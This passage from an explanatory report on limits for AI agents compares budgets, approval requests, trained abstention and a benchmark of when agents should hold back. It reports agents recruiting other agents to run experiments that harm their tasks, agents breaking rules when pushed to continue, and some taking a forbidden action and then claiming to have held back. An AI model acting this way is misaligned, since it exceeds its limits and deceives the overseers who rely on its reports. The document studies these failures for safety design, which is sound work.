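A budget can cut off a safety review as easily as a fraud, and can leave a job half done unless the harness also restores things to a safe state. It must also cover the whole project, because a limit on each agent doesn't stop others from taking over its work. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents sought out others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. Having little budget left made the recruits more useful to the group, and what they learned remained after their runs ended.

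### Asking before continuing

A developer can also make an agent ask a person before it takes certain steps. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed does this whenever its models of the person disagree enough. For reinforcement learning agents, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent's behavior close to that of such an imitator, on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This method has a formal guarantee, but nobody can yet compute the method exactly for a realistic system, so developers would have to use approximations, which may lose the guarantee.

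Current products use simpler rules, such as requiring an agent to ask before it changes a file. A tester can check whether the agent ever acts without asking, but testing whether the person will answer sensibly is harder. In Lee and colleagues' study, the trusting user was present at every checkpoint, and the open-weights agents broke the rules about as often as when they worked alone.

Users can often turn off an agent's requests for approval, and many do. Lee and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Frequent requests are tiresome, so human fatigue weakens this safeguard. If agents asked only before actions that are hard to undo, people would have fewer requests to answer and more reason to read them.

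### Trained abstention

A developer can instead train the model to recognize when it should not act. Liu and colleagues tested how well current models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should do what the user asks in one task, but refuse or ask for clarification in the other because of a problem such as missing information, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. It passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right.

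This design separates judgment from a general tendency to quit. An agent that always acts scores 0%, and so does one that always refuses. An agent that refuses at random 30% of the time passes 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs, and no rate of random refusal scores above 25%. Tiredness would produce this kind of random stopping, because it doesn't depend on whether the task contains a flaw.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, which scored 45.7% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should not. When the problem became apparent during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence.

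Being good at tasks did not make a model good at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers need to train abstaining as a separate goal.

They also sorted the runs in which the agent should have abstained. The agent abstained properly in 59.9% of them, went ahead in 19.7%, and in 2.6% took the forbidden action and then claimed to have held back. The remaining 17.8% were silent halts, in which the agent stopped without taking the action or telling the user why. Liu and colleagues count these as failures because the user learns nothing from them. Quitting would look like a silent halt in this test. A silent halt prevents the immediate harm, but the user may ask again without knowing that anything is wrong.

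These scores are rough because each model tried each task only once, language models generated the tasks, and GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, judged the agents' replies. However, three human reviewers rated 94% to 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Who controls the limit

| Limit | Who sets it | Can anyone test it? | Can a user remove it? |
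|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited quitting | Nobody; it depends on the training data | Only roughly, because it varies with the model, task and prompt | Yes, with reminders or restarts |
| Budget of time or steps | Whoever runs the harness | Yes, by running an agent up to the limit | Only if the user controls the harness |
| Asking before continuing | The developer or operator sets the rule, and a person answers | Yes for whether the agent asks; less easily for the quality of the answers | Often, by turning on automatic approval |
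| Trained abstention | The developer | Yes, with paired tasks, but only for the situations they cover | In part, through prompts or further training |

Inherited quitting does worst on all three questions. Nobody chose its level, so it has to be measured again in each new model. A budget is the most predictable of the four, but it stops harmful and useful tasks alike. Trained abstention can stop only the harmful ones, though not yet reliably, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that pressure to finish can weaken it. The commercial model followed every rule under the normal harness but broke a rule in 27.1% of runs when told to keep going.

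If one of the deliberate limits fails, another can still work. A company could cap the computing available to a whole project, require approval before actions that are hard to undo, and train its model to explain why it has stopped. The cap would still apply if the model failed to notice a problem, and the approval step could block a harmful action long before the project reached the cap.

These protections are much weaker against someone who runs an open-weights model on their own computers. That person controls the harness, can approve every request automatically and can retrain the model. If they rent computers instead, the provider can still limit how much computing they use, but a short harmful task may fit within that limit.
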